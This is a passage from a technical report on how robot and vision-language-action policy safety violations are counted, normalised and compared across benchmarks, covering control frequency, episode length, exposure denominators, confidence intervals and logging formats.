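Control frequency also changes what the robot does during training. Tallec and colleagues show that if a robot picks random actions with the same probability at every step, their effects cancel out as the steps get shorter. For example, if each step adds an independent random error of about 0.1 m/s to an arm's velocity, the arm drifts about 4.5 cm from its intended path over one second at 5 Hz, and 2.2 cm at 20 Hz. An arm that passes 3 cm from a shelf will therefore hit it much more often at 5 Hz. To keep the effect of random errors from depending on the frequency,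 they use errors that persist from one step to the next.

Reaction time matters even without random errors. At 0.25 m/s, an arm travels 5 cm between decisions at 5 Hz and 1.25 cm at 20 Hz. A fair test of control frequency would run the policy at each frequency and log every run at the same physics rate. Any remaining difference in contact time or events would then come from the robot's behaviour.

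### Steps without a fixed duration

None of these conversions works for Zhang and colleagues' robot, because its discrete actions do not represent equal amounts of time. If a real version of the robot drove its base at 0.4 m/s and moved its arm at 0.1 m/s, ten collision steps would last 2 s for 2 cm arm moves, 5 s for 20 cm base moves and 10 s for 10 cm arm moves.

Action size affects the cost here as control frequency does on other robots. Driving 2 m along a wall in 20 cm moves incurs a cost of up to 10. If the designers had chosen 10 cm moves, the same drive would incur up to 20. Doubling the budget wouldn't correct for this, because it would also double the allowance for arm collisions, even though the arm's moves would not have changed.

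The action size also affects which contacts count as violations. Under the blind-spot rule, a contact counts only if the robot saw the obstacle within a recent window of steps. A window of 100 steps could cover 20 m of driving or 2 m of small arm movements. The rule for unstable objects similarly depends on the simulator's frame length, because the simulator runs the physics for a set number of frames after its test push. With longer frames, an object has more time to fall, so more objects would count as unstable.

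To express the cost in seconds, Zhang and colleagues would need to give each action a duration and log contact while the action runs. The discount could then follow the clock:

$$w_t = \gamma^{\,\Delta t_0 + \Delta t_1 + \dots + \Delta t_{t-1}},$$

where w_t is the weight of a cost at step t, Δt_j is the duration of step j and γ is the discount per second. The same formula suits a VLA that takes longer over some decisions than others. When Zhang and colleagues moved a policy to a physical robot, they adjusted the simulator's action cycles to match the real machine's motion, so they may already have the timings that this needs.

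The comparison between ISA and FLaRe needs no correction for control frequency, because both policies choose from the same 20 actions under the same rules. The absolute numbers are much harder to transfer to other robots. A limit of 2.32 has no equivalent in seconds, and a robot with a different set of actions would need a new limit. An event count would transfer more easily, since one unbroken collision is one event whether the robot takes ten small steps or two large ones.

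## Correcting for episode length and stopping rules

Even at the same control frequency, two logs can be hard to compare if one policy ran three times as long, because it had three times as many chances to hit something. Event counts and contact time grow roughly in proportion to episode length. The probability that an episode is flagged also rises with length, but more and more slowly, since it can't exceed 1.

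### How the flag grows with length

Let p be the chance that the first violation of an episode happens at a given step, provided that none has happened before. If p is the same at every step, an episode of T steps stays clean with probability (1 − p)^T, so

$$P(V = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^T.$$

With a violation probability of p = 0.0005 per control step, or about one violation per 100 s at 20 Hz, the same robot behavior produces a violation in 9.5% of 200-step episodes, 25.9% of 600-step episodes and 95% of 6,000-step episodes.

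The same assumption gives a rule for converting a published rate V at length T to another length T′:

$$V' = 1 - (1 - V)^{T'/T}.$$

A rate of 25.9% for 600-step episodes converts to 9.5% for 200-step episodes. Dividing by three would give 8.6%, and the error grows with the rate. Dividing a 95% rate for 6,000-step episodes by ten gives 9.5% for 600-step episodes, when the true figure is 25.9%.

Constant risk per step is a poor model when contact clusters in one part of the task. Suppose an arm is only at risk during a 40-step grasp, with a 0.0025 chance of a violation at each of those steps. A 200-step task with one grasp then has a violation rate of 9.5%. Adding 400 steps of free movement leaves the rate at 9.5%, though the conversion rule would predict 25.9% for the 600-step task. The rate reaches 25.9% only if the longer task has three grasps.

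Results on LIBERO show how much a task's content can affect how often contact force is high. Averaged over the 18 policies in Fan and colleagues' published results, the share of episodes in which contact force exceeded 200 N was 1.8% for the Spatial tasks, 3.9% for Object, 20.9% for Goal and 22.3% for the long tasks. The Goal tasks are shorter than the long ones but have nearly the same rate, and they include jobs such as opening a cabinet drawer and inserting a wine bottle into a rack. A correction for length alone would make the Goal tasks look worse than the long ones and leave the large gap between Goal and Spatial unexplained.

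### What ends an episode

Most benchmarks end an episode when the robot succeeds and otherwise let it run to a time limit, so failures tend to be longer. With a per-step violation probability of p = 0.0005, a policy that succeeds in 200 steps and fails in 600 has at least one violation in 9.5% of its successes and 25.9% of its failures, even though the risk per step is the same in both.

Other setups end the episode at the first violation, which is a training technique but also affects reported results. The per-episode violation flag stays the same, but every other count stops at 1, so a policy that would have scraped a shelf for two seconds gets the same counts as one that tapped it. The success rate can also fall sharply. On the SafeLIBERO tasks where π0.5 succeeded in 67.5% of episodes, ending at the first collision would have cut that rate to 13.5%.

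Episodes that end early also contain fewer steps, so we estimate p by dividing the number of episodes with a violation by the number of steps the robots actually took. With p = 0.0005 and a limit of 600 steps, about 26 of 100 episodes end in a violation, and the robots take about 51,800 steps in total. Dividing 26 by 51,800 gives about 0.0005, whereas dividing by the nominal 60,000 gives 0.00043.

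If risk varies during the episode, a curve is better than a single rate. Let n_s be the number of episodes that are still running and still clean at step s, and d_s the number that have their first violation there. The estimated share with a violation by step t is

$$\hat V(t) = 1 - \prod_{s=0}^{t}\left(1 - \frac{d_s}{n_s}\right).$$

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator from medical statistics, where patients leave a study at different times. It assumes that if the ended episodes had continued, they would have had the same risk as those still running. That is doubtful for robots, because the episodes still running at step 400 are mostly the ones in which the robot is struggling.

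### Why failures contain more violations

Over 18,000 episodes, Fan and colleagues found violations in 58% of failures and 22% of successes. The table below uses their success and safety rates to make a separate calculation for each benchmark. The last column shows how many times longer failures would have to be than successes for length alone to explain the gap, assuming that risk is constant over time and equal in both groups.

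| Benchmark | Successes with a violation | Failures with a violation | Length ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19% | 56% | 3.8 |
| RoboCasa-365 | 46% | 58% | 1.4 |
| Both | 22% | 58% | 3.5 |

Pooling the benchmarks creates part of the combined gap, because nearly 90% of the successes come from LIBERO, where violations are rarer, and about two thirds of the failures come from RoboCasa-365. On RoboCasa-365 alone, the gap is 12 points, and failures lasting only 1.4 times as long as successes would account for it.

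Episode length is a less convincing explanation on LIBERO. For length alone to explain the difference, if failures ran for 300 steps, successes would have to finish in about 80 steps (4 s), which is quick for a pick-and-place task. Failures probably also contain worse behaviour. Difficult tasks may cause both failures and violations, and some violations cause the failure, for instance when the arm knocks its target out of reach.

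Fan and colleagues stored every episode step by step, so their data could be used to separate these explanations. For each task and starting scene, one could compare the share of eventual successes that contain a violation by, say, step 80 with the same share for eventual failures. If the shares are equal, longer exposure explains the gap. If the share is already higher among failures, the robot was behaving worse from the start, and the order of events would show whether the first violation came before the attempt went wrong.

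### Tests that no robot can pass

Zhang and colleagues built a set of tests with unfamiliar goals and instructions in which almost every attempt fails. The table compares the average cost on these tests with the average cost on ordinary object-finding. FLaRe and ISA both started from the SPOC model.

| Policy | Cost, ordinary navigation | Cost, impossible tasks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 12.356 | 71.68 | 5.8 |
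| SPOC | 13.504 | 14.63 | 1.1 |
| ISA | 1.854 | 2.20 | 1.2 |

FLaRe's cost per episode is almost six times as high on impossible tasks as on ordinary navigation, and longer episodes are unlikely to be the only reason. If every impossible episode ran to the 600-step limit, the cost was 0.119 per step. Ordinary episodes would have to average 103 steps to have the same cost per step. But FLaRe fails 17.8% of the ordinary tasks, and if those failures ran to the limit, they alone would contribute 107 steps to the average.

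A more likely explanation is that FLaRe's failed episodes have high costs in ordinary navigation as well as in the impossible tests. If all its cost on ordinary navigation came from failures, the average cost per failure would be 12.356 / 0.178 = 69.4, close to the 71.68 in the impossible tests. Zhang and colleagues find that FLaRe's cost is higher when it fails (a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success). They say that ISA's cost is largely decoupled from success because its correlation of −0.18 has a p-value of 0.014, and they test at the 1% level. That correlation would be significant at the more common 5% level.

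ISA's low cost of 2.20 could have accumulated over short episodes or over long, careful ones. Zhang and colleagues describe it as exploring cautiously for a while and then often barely moving. None of the robot's 20 actions is a command to wait, so a policy that gives up must either end the episode or keep making small movements. The number of steps and the distance moved in each test would show which it does.

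### What to divide by

A harm rate divides harm by exposure, the opportunity for harm, and the choice of exposure measure can reverse the ranking of two robots. Suppose two robots each try to fetch a cup 100 times. The faster robot completes 90 attempts, works for 1,000 s, travels 400 m and has 10 collisions. The slower one completes 60, works for 3,000 s, travels 600 m and has 12 collisions.

| Collisions per | Quick robot | Slow robot | Worse robot |
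|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 control steps (20 Hz) | 0.5 | 0.2 | quick |
| 1,000 seconds | 10 | 4 | quick |
| 100 metres | 2.5 | 2.0 | quick |
| 100 attempted tasks | 10 | 12 | slow |
| 100 completed tasks | 11.1 | 20 | slow |

A rate per second suits a robot that works a fixed shift, such as a floor cleaner, but a policy can lower it by taking longer over each task. A rate per control step has the same weakness and also changes with the control frequency. Distance travelled is a natural measure of exposure for driving, but it doesn't account for collisions by an arm that swings while the base stands still. For a household robot that acts on request, harm per attempted task is usually the best choice, because the owner wants to know how much harm to expect from a request such as fetching a cup. By that measure, a quick robot can be safer than a slow one even if it has more collisions per second.

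Harm per completed task matters if the owner repeats the request until it works. If attempts are independent, the expected harm per completed task is the harm per attempt divided by the success rate. On Zhang and colleagues' find-and-pick-up task, SPOC has an average cost of 13.97 per attempt and FLaRe 43.364. But SPOC succeeds only 14% of the time and FLaRe 60.5%, so SPOC's cost per completed task is 99.8 and FLaRe's is 71.7. ISA has the lowest cost by both measures, at 8.084 per attempt and 12.7 per completed task. In the impossible tests, the cost per completed task is meaningless because hardly any attempts succeed.

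Averaging raises another choice. Suppose one episode has 1 collision step in 10, and another has 1 in 590. With C_i the collision steps and T_i the length of episode i, there are two ways to combine them:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i}{T_i} = \frac{10\% + 0.17\%}{2} = 5.1\%, \qquad \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \frac{2}{600} = 0.33\%.$$

The ratio of totals is the share of all operating time spent in contact, so it is the right figure for estimating harm over a month of work. The mean of episode rates gives a 10-step episode as much weight as a 590-step one. That may be appropriate when each episode is a different task, but early stopping can distort the mean. If the short episode ended because of its collision, the stopping rule produced the 10%.

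### Safety-adjusted success

The safety-adjusted success rate of Lyu and colleagues scores each safe success as exp(−CC/T), which falls as cost per step rises, and scores every other episode 0. An inactive robot therefore scores 0, but a slow one can raise its score. A robot that finishes in 100 steps with a cost of 30 from near misses scores exp(−0.3) = 0.74. If it incurs the same cost but spends 200 more steps hovering at a safe distance, it scores exp(−0.1) = 0.90. Dividing the cost by a fixed length for each task, such as its time limit, would give both episodes the same score.

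Episode length may already be affecting the published scores. ACT has a safe success rate of 0.20 and an adjusted rate of 0.12, so its safe successes score 0.6 on average. Because the exponential is convex, their average cost per step must be at least −ln 0.6 = 0.51. ACT's normalised cost over all episodes is lower, at 0.39, even though the other episodes include every violation. Long failures with many low-cost steps could explain this by diluting the average, but so could the reported cost and the score being normalised differently.

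### Policies that do less

Even when every episode has the same length, a policy can look safe by hardly moving. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, used the racing car described earlier, whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. Their method adds a reward bonus when CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, rates the scene as similar to descriptions of safe driving. None of the policies completed even one of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes.

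These are four of the six methods. Distances are in the simulator's units, and progress is how much closer the car got to its next goal.

| Method | Distance | Progress | Cost | Cost per unit of distance | Cost per unit of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no budget | 5.69 | 2.294 | 342.0 | 60.1 | 149 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3.47 | 1.045 | 85.8 | 24.7 | 82 |
| CLIP bonus | 2.14 | 0.547 | 22.6 | 10.5 | 41 |
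| CLIP bonus, weighted by confidence | 2.31 | 0.395 | 15.7 | 6.8 | 40 |

Across all six methods, average cost and distance travelled have a correlation of 0.978, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that lower cost largely reflects less movement. However, distance does not fully explain the differences in cost. PPO drives 2.5 times as far as the confidence-weighted version but has 22 times its cost, and the correlation among individual episodes is only 0.382.

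Dividing cost by distance doesn't make the comparison fair either, because the simulator places barriers about ten times as often near the goals as elsewhere. A car that drives further therefore has a higher cost per unit of distance than one that stays near the start, even if it drives just as carefully. The two CLIP versions have almost the same cost per unit of progress, although one has a 30% lower cost per episode.

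Tetteh and Fleming found a similar pattern in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator. In the densest traffic, their method lowered the share of episodes that cost more than four times the budget from 31.6% to 19.4%. But 28.6% of its episodes had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Excluding those episodes changes the rates to 33.3% and 27.2%, which halves the improvement. Average reward rose from −653 to −468, but this doesn't rule out inactivity, since a parked car would probably score about zero. In medium traffic, the fall from 41% to 26% mentioned earlier disappeared in a stricter evaluation, which gave 26.0% without the method and 28.0% with it.

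Some good safety scores are not caused by inactivity. When Fan and colleagues left out the episodes in which the robot never touched anything, each policy's safety rate changed by at most 3.8 points on any task group.

One reply is that doing nothing is sometimes right. If someone asks for an object that isn't in the house, every further metre of searching adds risk with no chance of success, and a robot that gives up after a reasonable look is behaving well. Zhang and colleagues describe ISA's behaviour in the impossible tests this way, as safe by default. The argument is fairly strong because ISA also finds more objects than FLaRe when the task is possible, so its behaviour in the impossible tests does not come from a general tendency to give up.

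Cost per attempt is harder to defend as a safety measure when the robot fails a task it could have completed. When Zhang and colleagues changed the order of the instruction, ISA's success rate fell from 0.865 to 0.195 and its cost per attempt fell from 1.854 to 1.285. The policy became safer by that measure, but its cost per completed task tripled, from 2.1 to 6.6. If a person could still follow the reordered instruction, most of those failures were avoidable.

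A test that mixes possible and impossible tasks, and counts how often the robot gives up on each, would distinguish a robot that gives up appropriately from one that gives up too easily. The test should also record where the robot stops, because an arm that freezes with its elbow against a cupboard door keeps adding contact time until someone moves it.

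## Comparing published violation rates and reporting new ones

Two published violation rates are comparable only if both studies would count the same contacts as violations. The unit, the test conditions and the opportunity for harm must also match, or the reader has to convert them. The table compares nine studies on these points. Two of them are new to this report. VLA-Arena is a benchmark of 170 tasks with five task groups for safety, and LIBERO-Safety is a set of newly built safety tasks. The rows for these two and for ManiSkill-HAB are based on descriptions by Fan and colleagues. A dash marks a value that may be in the study's own paper or code but still has to be looked up.

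| Study | Unit | Trigger | Control step | Episode limit | What ends an episode | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | cost summed over steps | any of five rules on collisions and disturbed objects | one of 20 discrete actions | 600 actions | stop action or limit | all episodes |
| VLA-Arena | cost summed over the episode | constraints written into each task | — | — | — | — |
| SafeVLA-Bench | episode flag, depth of worst violation | any of eight rules, such as force above 200 N | 0.05 s | as in LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 | success or limit | all episodes, or successes |
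| ForesightSafety-VLA | graded cost, four outcomes | margin below a warning level (cost) or below zero (violation) | — | — | — | all episodes |
| SafeLIBERO | episode flag | any collision; force threshold — | 0.05 s | 300 or 550 steps | success or limit | all episodes |
| LIBERO-Safety | success that requires safety | safety conditions of each task | — | — | — | — |
| ManiSkill-HAB | force summed over steps, with a cap | robot's collision force | — | — | — | — |
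| ShieldVLA | summed cost, success without violation | safety margin below zero | differs by task | 400 steps for the arm, others — | contact, success or limit for the arm, others — | all episodes |
| VLN-SAFE | steps, events, episode flag | simulator shortens a forward move | one discrete move | 500 moves | stop action or limit | all episodes, or successes |

No two rows use the same unit, trigger and control step. SafeVLA-Bench and SafeLIBERO come closest, since both flag episodes on LIBERO tasks at 20 Hz. The VLA π0.5 was safe in 77.6% of SafeVLA-Bench episodes and avoided collisions in 17.1% of SafeLIBERO episodes. SafeLIBERO adds obstacles, which explains part of the gap, but the different triggers may also contribute. An arm that hits an obstacle with 50 N of force and moves it 2 mm passes SafeVLA-Bench, while a collision flag with no force threshold would count the contact.

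Success rates need the same care, because LIBERO-Safety and ShieldVLA do not count an episode with a violation as a success. Their success rates therefore correspond to the safe success rates of other studies.

Some differences don't fit in a column. Pham and colleagues found that only three of the papers they examined that report standard results for navigation in continuous environments state whether the simulator lets an agent slide along walls. In their own tests, this setting changed success rates by 11.7 to 39.5 percentage points. The choice of routes also matters. With the same trigger and sliding setting, 41.7% of ETP-R1's successes included contact on R2R-CE, compared with 79.1% on RxR-CE, which has longer paths, a different camera rig and a different robot body.

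### A procedure for two papers

A reader who wants to know which of two policies is safer can work through these steps:

1. Match the trigger. Write down which bodies, forces and movements each paper counts, and which tasks it exempts. If a contact would count in one paper and not in the other, stop here unless someone can rescore the logs.
2. Find the unit and the denominator. A "collision rate" can be a share of episodes, a share of successes, a share of steps or a number of events per metre.
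3. Convert what converts exactly. A collision avoidance rate is 100% minus the collision rate, collision steps of fixed length convert to seconds, and an unsafe success rate divided by the success rate gives the unsafe share of successes. Correct for control frequency and episode length where the papers give enough detail.
4. Bound the rest, using the rule that an episode's flag can't exceed its number of events, or its number of events its number of steps.
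5. Decline to rank the policies if the bounds overlap or if the test scenes differ in difficulty.

Readers can check whether two papers measure results the same way by comparing their figures for a shared baseline. Tayal and Nambi report costs for SafeVLA on two tasks that are close to those in the original paper by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that both teams add up cost in the same way. The success rates are far apart because the papers define success differently. A reader could therefore compare costs across the two papers with some confidence, but not success rates.

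### Two costs from SafeVLA

Suppose someone asks whether SafeVLA's policy for picking up objects violates safety in fewer episodes than VLA-Adapter, the safest policy on LIBERO, which violates safety in 18.0% of episodes.

The triggers differ, since SafeVLA's five rules include no limit on force or tilt. The procedure would stop at the first step, but continuing shows what we could have learned from the numbers if the triggers had matched.

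Because every violation costs at least 1, SafeVLA's average cost of 0.372 means that at most 37.2% of its episodes contained a violation. With one episode in each of the 171 test houses, the total cost is about 64. That could be 64 episodes with one violation each, or a single episode in which the robot got stuck for 64 steps, so the true share could be below 1%. VLA-Adapter's 18.0% is within that range, so these figures wouldn't show which policy had violations in a larger share of episodes, even if both tests used the same triggers.

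On the object-finding task, the average cost of 1.854 sets no such limit. Over 200 houses, it comes to about 371 units.

In the paper's plot of test episodes, no SafeVLA episode has a cost above 10. If the plot shows this task, at least 38 episodes (371 / 10, rounded up) contained a violation, which narrows the range for the share slightly, to between 19% and 100%.

The breakdown by rule is more useful than the overall total, which is too high to bound the share of episodes with a violation. The average costs for dangerous equipment, fragile collections and unstable objects add up to 0.145, so at most 14.5% of the episodes in that breakdown involved any of these three harms. When papers publish costs by rule, readers can bound how often rare, serious violations occur, even if frequent collisions make up most of the total.

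These bounds apply only to the test conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls, floors and doors, the average cost for picking up objects rose from 0.372 to 1.816. Because the new average is above 1, it no longer gives an upper bound on the violation rate, which was 37.2% before the change. The success rate fell only from 0.928 to 0.902.

### Intervals for flags

A violation rate is a proportion, so the Wilson interval described earlier applies. SafeVLA's 64 units of cost mean that at most 64 of its 171 episodes had a violation. The Wilson interval for 64 out of 171 is wide, running from 30.5% to 44.9%. The violation rate was therefore at most 37% in the houses tested, but the upper bound for similar houses in general is about 45%.

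Small gaps in a ranking often mean little. On LIBERO, VLA-Adapter has a safety rate of 82.0%, and the two policies tied for second have 81.5%. With 800 episodes per policy, that is a difference of four episodes.

The interval also assumes that episodes are independent draws from the same mixture of tasks. For OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the Wilson interval for the safety rate was 71.8% to 83.2%. The 200 episodes come from ten tasks with 20 episodes each, and the safety rate was 35% when the bowl stood next to a cookie box and 100% when it stood on the stove. The Wilson interval is suitable for a claim about these ten tasks, but to predict the rate on new bowl-picking tasks, we need to treat the ten task averages as the data. Their standard deviation is 18.9 points, which gives an interval from about 64% to 92%, more than twice as wide.

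Running both policies on the same starting scenes makes the comparison more precise. Pham and colleagues ran each agent with and without their collision guard on the same 1,839 episodes, in the same order and with the same random seed. For ETP-R1 under blocking, the guard turned 173 failures into successes and 46 successes into failures, a net gain of 127 episodes or 6.9 points. Only the 219 episodes whose outcomes changed contribute to that difference. The 95% interval for the gain is about ±1.5 points using the pairs, but would have been about ±3.2 points if the two runs had used unrelated episodes. The same calculation works for violation flags.

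### Intervals for steps, events and contact time

Collision steps come in runs, so treating each step as independent makes an average look far too precise. Suppose a policy scrapes the shelf for 40 steps in each of 10 episodes and touches nothing in the other 190. Its average is 2.0 collision steps per episode. If each episode has 600 steps, treating all 120,000 steps as independent gives an interval from 1.8 to 2.2.

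The remedy is to resample whole episodes, a method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 episodes at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average number of collision steps in this new set.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 averages as the interval.

In the example, a resampled set usually contains between 4 and 16 scraping episodes, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2. It is six times as wide as the first interval and reflects that the data contain only ten scrapes. The same method works for collision events, contact time, impulse and cost per metre. For a ratio such as events per metre, each resampled set needs its own totals of events and metres. Paired runs of an episode must be drawn together. If several episodes share a starting scene, resampling scenes is safer.

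Fan and colleagues calculate the interval for their severity index this way, with 10,000 resamples, and Pham and colleagues use 2,000 for their paired differences. Zhang and colleagues give average costs without intervals. In their results, recoloured surfaces alone raised the pick-up cost to 1.816, but recoloured surfaces combined with new lighting and new object materials gave 0.406. It would be odd if adding two more disturbances made the robot safer. The gap amounts to about 241 units of cost over 171 episodes, which a single robot stuck in a corner for 241 of its 600 steps would produce. Without an interval or the costs per episode, a reader can't tell whether the colour change exposed a real weakness or the higher cost was a chance result in one house.

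The bootstrap can't produce an event that didn't occur in the test. If one of 200 episodes contains a severe crash, 37% of the resampled sets leave it out, and the interval is unstable. If no episode contains a violation, every resampled set averages 0, so the interval is from 0 to 0.

### When no violation occurs

A clean test needs a separate calculation. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean test is

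$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 200 clean episodes, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate is 1.5%. The two-sided Wilson interval gives 1.9% because it leaves 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one. Lyu and colleagues run 50 episodes for each combination of policy, task and setting. If all 50 are clean, the one-sided limit is 5.8%.

The number n must match the denominator of the rate. On LIBERO's Object tasks, OpenVLA-7B had no unsafe successes in 200 episodes, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on unsafe successes as a share of all episodes. Only 139 episodes succeeded, so the upper limit as a share of successes is 2.1%. These limits do not show that the policy is safe, because 14.5% of its episodes on these tasks contained a violation, all of them failures.

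For a rate over time, the corresponding limit is 3 divided by the total time, if events occur independently at a constant rate. If the shelf arm has no collisions in 200 episodes of 30 s, a total of 100 minutes, its true rate could still be 1.8 per hour.

These limits mean that verifying rare harm takes many trials. The household robot whose owner accepts one breakage in 600 tasks would need to complete 1,796 consecutive tasks without a breakage to show, at the 95% confidence level, that its breakage rate is no higher than that. At 20 tasks a day, this takes about 90 days. A single breakage would lengthen the test.

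### Logs that others can recount

Most of the problems above disappear if researchers publish the contact record as well as the totals. Fan and colleagues could rescore their episodes under other force limits because they had stored the forces. They also scored one policy on LIBERO from an existing run by randomly drawing 20 episodes per task from the 200 in that run.

TouchSafeBench, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is a good example of logging contact by type. At every step, each of its 2,940 episodes has separate flags for contact with the room and with the person, the positions of the robot and the person, and images from four viewpoints. Readers can use these flags to count collision steps by type, join neighbouring steps into events, and convert steps to seconds at 30 Hz. For example, ten steps in a row with the room flag set are one event of about 0.33 s.

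The flags don't include the force or the name of the object, so a reader can't tell a brush against a curtain from a blow to a glass cabinet. Contact with the person ends the episode, so a person flag on the last step means that contact ended it. For the other episodes, a reader can't tell from the flags alone whether the robot finished the task or reached the time limit.

Zhang and colleagues' accident record fills one of these gaps. For each accident, it lists the objects in view, the robot's action, the object the robot hit, and an index that appears to number the steps. In their example, a robot looking for a bed moves ahead into a door at index 1 and again at index 2. That is two collision steps and one event, and the record shows that the door was in view both times.

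A log that supports every count in the earlier sections needs only a few fields:

| Field | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Start time and duration of each step | contact time, changes of control frequency |
| Seconds of contact, new contacts and highest force in the step | any unit, any force limit |
| The two bodies that touched | events per object, separate counts for people |
| Success, episode length and time limit | four outcomes, rates per second or per attempt |
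| Reason the episode ended | separating collisions, successes, time limits and the robot's own decision to stop |
| Task, starting scene and random seed | pairing episodes, resampling by scene |

The log should include contacts below the force limit too, so that others can recompute violation rates with a lower limit. It should also distinguish a missing measurement from a zero. In Fan and colleagues' format, a rule that lacks its signal gets an empty result, and the scoring program skips it instead of counting it as satisfied. Contact lists are small compared with camera images. At three contacts per step and 50 bytes per contact, a 600-step episode takes about 90 kB.

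### Figures to report together

Few readers will recount the logs, so a paper still needs a short set of figures. These five cover most of the questions in this area:

- The number of safe successes, unsafe successes, safe failures and unsafe failures, out of all attempted episodes.
- Collision events per attempted task, with the longest gap that the count merges.
- Contact time per attempted task, or collision steps if the steps have no fixed duration.
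- The median and the highest peak force among unsafe episodes, where the robot or simulator can measure force.
- The average episode length and the number of episodes that ended for each reason.

The first three need 95% intervals, and any contact with people needs its own line. The trigger and the simulator settings belong in the caption, because readers often copy a table without the text around it. For example, a paper could report that 36 of 200 attempts contained a violation (18.0%, interval 13.3–23.9%), 24 of them successes and 12 failures. Readers can calculate all the rates of unsafe behaviour from these counts and the success rate.

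The main objection to reporting five figures is that a developer can pick the most flattering one. Pham and colleagues state in their summary that the guard removes 62–98% of collision steps, but not that collision events rose for three of the five agents. They report the rise in their results, but a reader who sees only the summary will quote the better number. A flattering figure can also arise by chance. If two policies were equally safe and the five figures were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one figure showed a significant difference at the 5% level. The figures overlap, so the real chance is somewhat lower.

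A developer who publishes only one figure can still calculate all five and choose the best. A better safeguard is to name the main figure before the tests begin, then publish all five in a fixed order whatever the results. Pham and colleagues similarly fixed their guard's clearance threshold at 5 cm before the evaluation and kept it for their main result, although 10 cm later gave ETP-R1 more successes (59.1% against 57.4%) and more collision-free successes (47.0% against 39.2%). Advertisements and news reports will still quote one figure at a time, but if the log is public, a competitor or safety inspector can calculate the others in an afternoon.
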